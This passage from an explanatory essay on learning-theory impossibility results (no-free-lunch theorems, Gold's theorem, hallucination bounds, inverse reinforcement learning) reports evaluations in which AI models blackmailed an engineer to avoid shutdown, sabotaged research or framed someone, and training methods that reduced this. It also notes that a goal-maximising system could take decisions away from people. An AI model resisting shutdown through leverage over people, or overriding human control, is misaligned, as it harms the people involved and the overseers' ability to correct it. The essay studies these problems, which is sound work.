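The second episode involves a theorem that limits how reliably a model can reason with retrieved documents. For a twelve-step question about financial regulation, with a 3% chance of error at each step, the limit is 31%. Guo's complete system, which also used fine-tuning and audits by other models, answered 87% of 300 questions correctly. Guo attributes the 56-point difference to the additional components and their interactions, although removing fine-tuning or the audits individually lowered accuracy by only 15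 and 12 points. A system cannot exceed a proved upper limit that applies to it, so either the theorem doesn't cover the complete system, and is a poor guide to building one, or one of its assumptions is false. The thesis states elsewhere that a specification is incorrect if a system crosses its boundary without the predicted loss, and that test should have been applied to this result.

The fairness theorem is much less open to this objection, because the bank can calculate the consequences of each option before choosing one. If the false positive rates then differ from those given by the formula, someone has made a counting error.

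## Does the real world resemble the worlds that no-free-lunch theorems average over?

The bank in the fairness example can check whether the theorem's assumptions hold by counting how many applicants default. Such checks are harder for other theorems, and much of the disagreement between the three views is about whether a theorem's assumptions describe the actual world. The no-free-lunch theorems are a good test case because, on one reading, they imply that no learning method is better than any other. If that were true of the actual world, a model's good behavior in the past would be no reason to expect good behavior in the future.

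### Three breakfasts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the basic result with another oatmeal example. Each morning, before tasting the bowl, we predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), based only on how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The table shows how many wrong predictions two of these rules make in each history. Both predict T on the first morning. After that, one predicts the same outcome as the day before, and the other predicts the opposite.

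| Rule | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each of the 128 rules has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, which averages to 1/2. On any morning, one outcome makes the prediction right and the other makes it wrong, so for any given rule, each pattern of hits and misses occurs in exactly one history. One pattern has no misses, three have one miss, three have two, and one has three.

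David Wolpert proved a general version of the no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a learner sees some labeled examples. If every way of labeling the inputs is equally likely, every learner mislabels half of the inputs it hasn't seen, on average.

In a standard textbook's version of the no-free-lunch theorem, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, for any learner and any sample size up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the learner's expected error is at least 1/4, although some other learner makes no errors on it. This version doesn't assume that all labelings are equally likely.

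1. As in Suzuki and colleagues' lower bound, draw the sample evenly from twice as many inputs, so that at least half of them remain unseen.
2. Averaged over all labelings, the learner is wrong about half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
3. At least one labeling must therefore give an error of 1/4 or more. That labeling is the task.
4. A learner that ignores the data and always outputs this labeling gets everything right.

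Real samples easily meet the condition on size. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and no dataset will ever contain half of them. But the result shows only that every learner does badly on some task. It gives no reason to think that anyone will want to solve that task.

### Wolpert's defense

Wolpert concluded in the 1990s that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". His most striking example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between models. In its simplest form, it tests each model on examples held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the one with the most errors. If all labelings are equally likely, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs.

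Critics objected that real problems are not all equally likely. Wolpert (2020) replies in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never advocated the uniform distribution and uses it only as a tool. He wants to establish that a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is given.

In the breakfast example, suppose the first bowl is equally likely to be tasty or not, and each later bowl matches the one before it 90% of the time. The same-as-yesterday rule then errs on 50% of first mornings and 10% of the others, or 23% overall. The opposite rule errs 77% of the time. If bowls match only 10% of the time, the two error rates swap. So pointing out that the eight histories aren't equally likely doesn't by itself give a reason to prefer either rule, because the true probabilities might favor the other one. Wolpert adds that the rules tie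 again if we also average over all possible probability distributions.

He grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation resembles the scientific method, in which researchers judge theories by how well they predict new experiments. But he thinks nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that would justify cross-validation. He makes a similar complaint about attempts to prove Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. He thinks these proofs assume from the start that simple explanations are more probable, sometimes implicitly.

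### Two replies from learning theory

Sterkenburg and Grünwald first reply that the uniform average assumes what it appears to prove. If all eight histories are equally likely, then after two tasty bowls the third is still equally likely to be tasty or not, so the first two provide no information about it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. After a million 1s, someone who believes in the uniform distribution must still give the next number an even chance of being 0. Every method performs equally badly in such a world because there is nothing to learn.

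Wolpert demands that his critics justify a distribution other than the uniform one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he hasn't justified his own, and that averaging over distributions doesn't help, since he weights those evenly too and that also needs justifying. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to possible worlds at all. Their reply seems right against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't refute Wolpert's weaker claim that mathematics alone cannot show which learner will do well.

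Their second reply is that one can justify a standard method relative to the candidate rules or models that it receives as an input. Suppose we have m trained models and v held-out examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the chosen model will later face. The expected error of the model that cross-validation picks is at most

error of the best candidate + √(ln m / 2v).

For 100 million models and 20,000 examples, the second term is 2.1 percentage points. If the best candidate has an error rate of 5% and the worst 95%, cross-validation picks a model with an average error rate of at most about 7%, and anti-cross-validation picks one with an average error rate of at least about 93%. The formula requires no assumption about which labelings are likely.

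This is consistent with the theorem that the two methods tie on average. In most of the worlds that Wolpert's average covers, the labels follow no pattern, every candidate errs about half the time, and the choice between them hardly matters. Anti-cross-validation can win in such worlds, but only by a little. It can never pick a model better than the best candidate, so when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, its lead can't exceed about 2.1 points. Cross-validation can win by more than 85 points. In the uniform average, a huge number of tiny wins for anti-cross-validation cancels a small number of large wins for cross-validation. Wolpert suggests that this kind of imbalance might eventually provide a reason to prefer cross-validation.

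Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge two gaps in this justification for cross-validation. It guarantees only that the chosen model will be close to the best candidate, so if the best candidate errs 45% of the time, the chosen model will err about as often. It also assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. A developer who tests a chatbot on conversations and then lets it operate a company's email can't rely on that assumption.

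They draw a parallel with David Hume's argument that we cannot justify inferring the future from the past without assuming that nature is uniform. Following the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, they hold that every inference needs some assumption, but that different inferences can rest on different ones. A doctor and a weather forecaster can each defend their own assumptions without a theory of the whole universe. But they concede that this works less well for deep learning, because it is hard to separate a neural network's method from the assumptions built into it. To find those assumptions, one has to examine how the network behaves.

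### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues studied this question with experiments on both data and networks. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Short programs are scarce, so at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. If real data came from a uniform distribution, it could almost never be compressed by even ten bits.

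Real data compress easily. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling it at random. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes. They calculate that the chance of uniformly random data compressing as well as the reviews is less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

However, the no-free-lunch theorems average over labels, and a dataset can have orderly inputs but random labels. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used trained networks to compress the labels. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 90%, a million binary labels can be stored in about 152,000 bits plus a description of the network, instead of a million bits. The method saved substantial space on most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard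 datasets of small photographs.

This shows that the labels in these datasets aren't random. But a network that predicts labels well can nearly always compress them if there are enough labels, so the result mostly restates, in bits, what people already knew, that learning works on these datasets. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers another explanation for the simplicity of real datasets, that it comes partly from how people classify things and collect and assemble data. If so, an AI system may not find the same simplicity in situations that nobody has prepared for it.

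### Evidence that neural networks prefer simple rules

Data can be simple without suiting a particular learner, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested which data networks learn well. They converted each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on these images. Neighboring pixels were unrelated, yet the networks predicted the labels well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how much the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

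In another experiment, they gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, number sequences generated by formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Larger versions of the model gave higher probabilities to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that even untrained networks have this preference. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from each of several versions of GPT-2 and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

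| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.4 |
| GPT-2, untrained (three sizes) | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.4 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.3 |

The difference between the first two rows is far too large to be due to chance, but it is only 0.4 out of 98. Untrained networks showed a clearer preference when the sequences were ten bits long. At 100 bits, nearly all of the preference came from training on text, which suggests that a language model's inductive bias depends heavily on its training data.

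They also dispute the common inference that every problem needs its own specialized learner. They combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. On CIFAR-10, the combination scored 93.9%, compared with 72.0% for the large network alone. On the much bigger ImageNet, it scored 81.1%, compared with 69.8% for the small network. On CIFAR-100, it scored three points lower than the small network. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models.

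### A theorem that does not average

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) makes this dismissal harder to accept because its results don't use an average. In the simplest case, a learner predicts each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Belot proves that every learner succeeds on a countable set of sequences and fails on an uncountable one. The members of a countable set can be listed one after another, while an uncountable set is too large for any such list. After a successful learner makes its last mistake, its predictions match the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it succeeds on is therefore determined by a finite opening and the learner's predictions from there, and there are only countably many finite openings.

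Every learner has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite and succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. No learner is best, because for any learner, another succeeds on all the same sequences and at least one more.

If the real world is simple, most of these sequences never occur, but simplicity in general does not rule out every sequence that defeats a given learner. As in the diagonal argument, one can take any learner that a program can run and build a sequence that always contradicts its prediction. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the learner's own. Goldblum and colleagues needed about 2.5 kilobytes of code to define a network and decode its compressed labels. If a complete learner fits in a few kilobytes, so does a description of a sequence that defeats it, which makes that sequence extremely simple by Kolmogorov's measure.

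Some ideal predictors favor short programs and eventually learn every source of data that a program can simulate. Belot points out that no program can calculate their predictions in the ordinary sense. It can only produce a series of estimates that eventually settle, without indicating when they have. So a learner that people can actually run has to favor some simple worlds over others.

None of this makes hostile sequences likely. To produce the one described above, something has to run the learner and contradict it at every step, which ordinary data don't do. Belot also notes that learning becomes easy under stronger assumptions, such as that the sequence comes from repeated flips of one biased coin. He concludes that to choose a way of learning is "to make a bet about what the world is like". Goldblum and colleagues provide good evidence that this bet succeeds for neural networks on many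 familiar kinds of data. That is a reason to ignore the uniform average, but it doesn't show that the bet will also succeed in unfamiliar situations.

### Why good examples do not guarantee good behavior

For AI safety, the most important part of these theorems is that training examples alone never determine what a model will do in new situations, which holds without averaging over possible worlds. Wu and colleagues have proved a related limit for models that must not hallucinate. A developer's claim that a model's good behavior will carry over to new situations depends on the model's inductive bias, and the developer has to test that claim.

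A preference for simple rules can lead a learner to use a shortcut instead of the rule its developer intended. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as compression, where the learner tries to minimize the total bits needed to describe its rule and correct the rule's errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no corrections. The shortcut uses fewer total bits up to 10,000 examples, after which the intended rule uses fewer. Networks in their experiments switched from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts.

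More data therefore helps only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails. The rules "refuse when the request looks like one of the training scenarios" and "refuse when the action is wrong" may fit every training example equally well. If they do, a million more examples of the same kind won't make the model more likely to learn the second rule.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification for their behavior, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

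### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has tested such a claim in more detail. In earlier experiments, it placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behavior out of a related model, Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

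| Additional training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

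The most surprising result is in the second row, where the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third even though every example showed the model declining an opportunity much like those in the test. The examples in the last row are much less like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on examples in which the model faces the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate of misbehavior was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

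They then used a broader automated assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehavior and doesn't resemble the training examples. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on this assessment, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. So two models that misbehave equally rarely in the test scenarios can behave differently elsewhere, and a developer who ran only the first test would have missed the difference.

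Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the original fault came from a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. In situations outside that training, they think, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories in which AI systems behave badly. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Such improvements persisted through further reinforcement learning.

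These results suggest that developers can change a language model's inductive bias and measure the effect, which is a more hopeful conclusion than one might draw from Wolpert's theorem. But the broader assessment also covers only a finite set of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and lack systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models.

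According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter summary of the study, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas built like those in the evaluation, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 or later models on such dilemmas, so their perfect scores are better evidence that good behavior carries over to situations unlike those in training.

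## Does the learner get the kind of data that the proof withholds?

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the kind of training data can matter more than the amount. Several impossibility proofs go further and show that a learner can fail even with unlimited data if all of it is of one kind, such as correct examples. How much such a proof matters in practice depends on whether developers can supply the kind of data it leaves out.

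### Learning a set from its members

In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can work out a language from correct sentences alone. A language here is any set of strings, so the question also applies to a set of true statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, retell Gold's negative answer with sets of integers, and the argument needs only these:

- all integers from 0 up
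- all integers from −1 up, from −2 up, from −3 up, and so on
- all integers, positive and negative

An adversary picks one of the sets and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each number, the learner guesses which set the adversary picked. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

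The adversary can defeat any learner in this way:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up".
2. Then reveal −1 and continue upward until the learner guesses "from −1 up".
3. Then reveal −2, and so on.

If the learner never makes the guess during some stage, it fails on the set the adversary is revealing at that stage. If it makes the guess at every stage, the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the right answer is "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

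This holds however much computing power the learner has, because correct examples can show that a guess is too small but never that it is too large. A learner that starts by guessing "all integers" will never see an example that contradicts that guess.

Negative examples solve the problem. Suppose the adversary must eventually mention every integer and say whether it belongs to the set. The learner can then guess "all integers" until it sees a number that doesn't belong, and after that guess "every integer from the smallest member seen so far upward". These guesses are eventually right whichever set the adversary chose.

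*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes Gold's theorem as applying to any family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. In 1980, Dana Angluin determined exactly which families a learner can identify from correct examples, and few interesting ones qualify. One family that qualifies is made up of the set of multiples of 1, the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 3 and so on. The learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which eventually settles on the answer.

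Whether negative examples exist depends on the subject. They are easy to get for a programming language, because a compiler rejects invalid programs. Other information can help too. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a paper on generating mathematics, lists a recent result that many formal languages become identifiable if the learner also sees the steps by which a machine accepts each string. Programmers can record such steps for software, but most facts about the world have no comparable steps to record.

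### Generating without identifying

A language model only has to produce new valid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove is far easier than identifying the language it is learning. In the integer example, the learner can always name a number larger than any it has seen, since that number belongs to every set on the list.

Their theorem covers every countable list of infinite candidate languages, provided that the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. After t examples, the learner does the following:

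1. Take the first t candidates and discard those that lack one of the examples.
2. From the rest, keep each candidate that lies entirely inside every earlier one that survived. This leaves a chain of sets, each inside the one before.
3. Output a new string from the last set in the chain.

Suppose the true language is candidate 50. Some of the 49 candidates before it may lack a member of the true language, and the learner discards each one once a member it lacks appears. After that, every earlier candidate that survives contains the true language, so the true language belongs to the chain. The last set in the chain is therefore the true language or a subset of it, so everything the learner outputs is valid. A refined version of the method checks step 2 only on finite parts of the sets.

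In general, the learner can't tell when it has reached this point. It makes only finitely many errors, but a user doesn't know which outputs came after the last error. If the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can say in advance how many examples are enough.

Their theorem doesn't conflict with the hallucination bound, under which nearly every date that a model gives for an unseen birthday is wrong, because the possible birthdays of infinitely many people form an uncountable family. Each person adds a free choice among 365 dates. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that in some uncountable families, every learner faces a language from which it never produces a valid new string. The same is true of birthdays, because an adversary can withhold each date until the learner has guessed and then choose a different one.

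Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that may keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. This allowance makes generation possible for some uncountable families where it otherwise isn't, even if the error rate must approach zero. Each increase in the permitted rate adds more families. The allowance is unnecessary for countable families.

### The price in breadth

A learner that always names a larger number will never produce −5, even if the set contains all integers. A model that avoided both errors and omissions could eventually output every unseen member of the language and nothing else. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that no language model can do this for a family of languages that learners can't identify from correct examples.

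We can see why from the integer sets. Suppose a model had this property, and we could check whether it would ever output a given number. After t examples, we look for the smallest k from 1 to t such that −k is not among the examples and the model can't output it. If we find one, we guess "from −(k − 1) up". Otherwise, we guess "all integers". Once the model's possible outputs match the set's unseen members, these guesses soon become right and stay right. We would then have identified the set, which Gold's theorem rules out.

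Kalavasis and colleagues show that such checks are always possible in principle for models that write one piece of text at a time, including current language models, even when they use other programs. The limit also applies when the model may leave out finitely many strings, as long as the model eventually stops changing.

Larger omissions do help. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a method by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that works for every countable list and produces at least half of the language's strings, counted in a fixed order. No method can guarantee more, because the examples can make up the other half and the method may not repeat them.

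Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner given negative examples can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable family. People supply some of these examples during post-training when they mark answers as wrong. The breadth a system needs depends on its purpose. A medical chatbot, for example, has to cover the questions that patients ask.

### A choice between two models

Gold's learner has infinitely many candidates. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves a limit for a learner that must output one of only two fixed models and whose training data are all true.

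Suppose one model makes statements only about chemistry and the other only about geography. In world A, everything the chemistry model could output is true, while true statements about geography are scattered thinly among false ones. In world B, the two subjects are swapped. In both worlds, the training data is split evenly between chemistry and geography.

The learner can tell the worlds apart only if a statement appears twice, because repeats are more likely in the subject with fewer true statements. With 1,000 training examples and well over two million scattered truths, there will probably be no repeat. In at least one of the worlds, the learner therefore picks the wrong model at least a third of the time. Nearly everything the wrong model outputs is false, although the other model would have made no errors. A larger sample doesn't solve this, since for every sample size there are worlds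 with enough scattered truths to make a repeat unlikely.

This proof depends on the learner having to choose one of the two models. A learner that may output any model can avoid errors by choosing one that only repeats the training data, so Wu and colleagues also require the model to be as informative as the source of the data. For example, the model might have to produce statements outside the training data at least as often as the source does.

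They show that a learner can achieve this if it knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the set of true statements. The learner keeps every set in the class that includes all the training examples. It then picks the most informative model that would rarely err, whichever of those sets is the true one. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples it needs is at most

(VC dimension × ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

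where ε is the permitted hallucination rate and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Wu and colleagues note that the method isn't computationally efficient.

The class must also be known in advance, and a finite VC dimension can still be very large. For the birthdays of N people, the VC dimension is N. It is at least N because any pattern of right and wrong dates is possible if we propose one date for each person, and it is no higher because two dates for the same person can't both be right. For a hallucination rate of 1%, the formula gives about 460 examples per person, before the constant factor. With that many, a model could just memorize the birthdays. Restricting the class helps much more with facts that follow rules, such as spelling and arithmetic.

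A learner that must choose between fixed models can still fail even if it knows the class. Suppose there are two possible sets of 100 true statements, with one statement in common, and the training data only repeat that statement. If each available model generates statements uniformly from one of the sets, the learner has to guess which model to use, and the wrong one hallucinates 99% of the time. A learner free to output any model could avoid hallucinating by repeating the shared statement.

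Wu and colleagues see human feedback in post-training as a practical way to add knowledge about the facts. Learners do get this feedback, but nobody has shown that it confines the facts to a class small enough for the theorem to be useful.

### Detecting hallucinations

If a model can't avoid errors, another program might still catch them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees true statements one by one and can check whether the model would output any given statement. The detector has to decide whether the model ever outputs a false statement. They prove that such a detector can succeed on exactly those families of possible worlds that a learner can identify from correct examples.

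If a learner can identify the true world, a detector can look for outputs that are false in it. To prove the converse, Karbasi and colleagues use a detector to identify the world. They treat each candidate world as if it were a language model's output. They discard any candidate that lacks one of the examples or in which the detector finds falsehoods. The first candidate left on the list is eventually the true world.

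Suppose, in the integer example, that the true set is every integer from −3 up and the model can output any integer. A detector given only members of the set can't rule out that −4 will appear later.

Karbasi and colleagues use the sets of multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as an example, and write that no detector exists for this family. This is a mistake, because a learner can identify each set from the greatest common divisor of the examples it sees, so a detector exists by their own theorem. The mistake doesn't affect their general result.

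Labeled errors remove the limit for every countable family. If every possible statement eventually appears with a label of true or false, the detector can wait for a false statement that the model would output and then flag the model. Until that statement appears, the detector reports no errors, and nobody knows how long that will take, so a "no errors" report never proves that the model has none. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors are enough and what happens when some labels are wrong.

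In practice, people label only a tiny share of possible statements, but those labels can still help a great deal. Karbasi and colleagues cite Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using sentences labeled true or false. The classifier did much better than methods based on the model's probabilities.

An operator also usually needs to answer an easier question than the theorem's. A hospital wants to know whether a particular answer about a dose is false, not whether the model ever errs. A detector that caught 95% of false answers would not meet the theorem's requirement, but it would still prevent most of the harm. Labels are hardest to get where experts can't judge the answers, so the theorem is most relevant to systems that work beyond human expertise.

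### Separating a person's goals from their mistakes

Developers might want an AI system to learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, so the system has to work out which actions serve a person's goals and which are errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the system can't tell them apart from behavior alone.

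Armstrong and Mindermann call what a person would do in every situation the person's policy. They model it as the result of a reward function, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and errors. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help it identify the reward function.

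Suppose Mira stays up late on most weeknights and is tired the next day. Here are five explanations:

| Mira's goal | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be rested | She gives too much weight to the next hour |
| To be tired | She pursues the opposite of her goal, and gives too much weight to the next hour |
| To do exactly what she does | She is perfectly rational |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always does the worst thing for her goal |
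| None | She follows fixed habits that no goal could change |

All five predict the same behavior in every situation. Most people would choose the first, but a system that settled on "to be tired" would try to make her more tired. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how bad such mistakes can be. Whatever a system does without knowing the goal, there is a possible goal for which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

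Other no-free-lunch results become much weaker if one assumes that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this assumption doesn't help here when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Given any planner and reward function, the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" produces the policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
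2. Another short instruction turns the policy into an explanation, such as "her goal is to do whatever the policy does". The explanations in which Mira is perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or a creature of habit are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few more symbols. "To be tired" is therefore about as simple as "to be rested".

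Even if the shortest way to predict Mira's behavior is to describe her real goal and biases, we can still explain her behavior as perfectly rational. We can use the same description to calculate what she will do, then define her goal as doing exactly that.

The proof requires a programming language that can express these instructions briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's goals would need a figure for every such bias. If those figures made the explanation 1,000 bits longer than an absurd one, a learner that halved an explanation's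 probability for every extra bit would assign it a probability 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower.

### Assumptions that could help

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. They must therefore share assumptions, not derived from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

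A common assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, which means that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^value. This rules out Mira pursuing the opposite of her goal. But if she stays up late on nine nights out of ten even though she would rather sleep, the system wrongly infers that she values staying up more than sleeping, by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider the assumption too strong. They see more promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit a person whose errors are systematic.

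Examining how somebody reaches a decision may also help. Imagine that Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, which she could do for either of two opposite goals. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and has inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand.

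If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance exceeds 50%. We would then conclude that she wants the money, though we would still be assuming that the quantity labeled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Researchers can inspect an AI system in this way more easily than a human brain.

Much of the missing information exists. People say what they want, regret their mistakes and write about other people's mistakes, and language models train on such text. In the formal model, speech is just more behavior, and a planner could make Mira always say the opposite of what she wants, so a learner has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't identify every bias. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers consistently prefer confident answers to correct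 ones, a system that treats their errors as random will learn that people want confidence, and more ratings of the same kind will strengthen that conclusion.

Even a system that identified the right goal might not leave people in control. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system maximizing an irrational person's goal would have a reason to take decisions away from that person.

### When more data cannot settle the question

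In 2019, Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning problem in which the learner sees random numbers from an unknown source that produces only finitely many different values between 0 and 1. The learner must return a finite set of numbers that accounts for most of the source's output. Whether some fixed number of examples is enough for every such source depends on the axioms of mathematics.

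The answer involves the continuum hypothesis. As Lev Reyzin explains in a commentary, this hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If it is true, some fixed number of examples is enough, but under other assumptions equally compatible with the axioms, no number of examples is enough.

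Chow (2019) writes in *Learnability* that there is "less to this result than meets the eye", because it depends on uncountable sets. If the source could use only a countable set of numbers, the learner could put them in a list and return everything up to the sampled number furthest down the list. After 99 examples, the chance that the next number lies beyond that point is at most 1%. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they can represent only finitely many.

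The result also depends on counting any function from samples to answers as a learner, even if no program can compute it. A summary by Packt Hub traces the difficulty to this definition, and Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, also suggests that the problem may not be so undecidable after all. The proof lacks an axiom that a developer working with real computers doesn't need.

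A 2026 paper in Nature Communications by Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko concerns the more practical problem of learning from observations how a system such as an ocean or a brain changes over time. According to the University of Cambridge, they used Koopman operator learning, which converts complicated nonlinear behavior into a linear form that is easier to analyze. They then designed mathematical systems to defeat any learning algorithm, much as Gold's adversary does.

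Colbrook and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some cases, an algorithm can't tell when it has seen enough data, as with Gold's integer sets. In others, the relevant patterns are hidden or hard to tell apart. Antipov (2026) explains in a Russian news report, *У ИИ действительно нет пределов*, that two mechanisms can produce nearly identical data and later lead to opposite outcomes. Colbrook and colleagues also classify problems by how many successive steps a solution requires. If the data don't support those steps in the right order, no algorithm can do better than 50/50, even with infinite data.

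Long-term prediction also becomes unreliable in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in starting conditions grow into large ones. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. The university suggests that a similar instability may explain why chatbots drift into making things up in long answers. Antipov cautions that the paper doesn't prove this, since language models work differently and their errors also depend on training and on how they generate text.

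Colbrook and colleagues provide an algorithm for learnable systems, with built-in error bounds that indicate when its answers are reliable. They tested it on more than 40 years of Arctic sea ice data. It found hidden patterns in the ice's decline and outperformed leading AI models while running on an ordinary laptop. The sea ice evidently has enough structure for learning to work, which the adversarial systems are designed to lack. A developer can't assume that a new system has such structure, but error bounds can help check.

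## What does it cost to avoid the hallucination bound?

Developers can escape the bound on invented facts by training a model that isn't calibrated, or by letting it decline questions at a higher rate than in its training data. Das and Srivastava proved that the first way works only if the model also produces fewer new statements. Either way, the model may give fewer correct answers or cover a narrower range of topics. Whether the bound matters in practice depends on how much developers must give up to avoid it, which experiments can measure.

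### Repeating facts to break calibration

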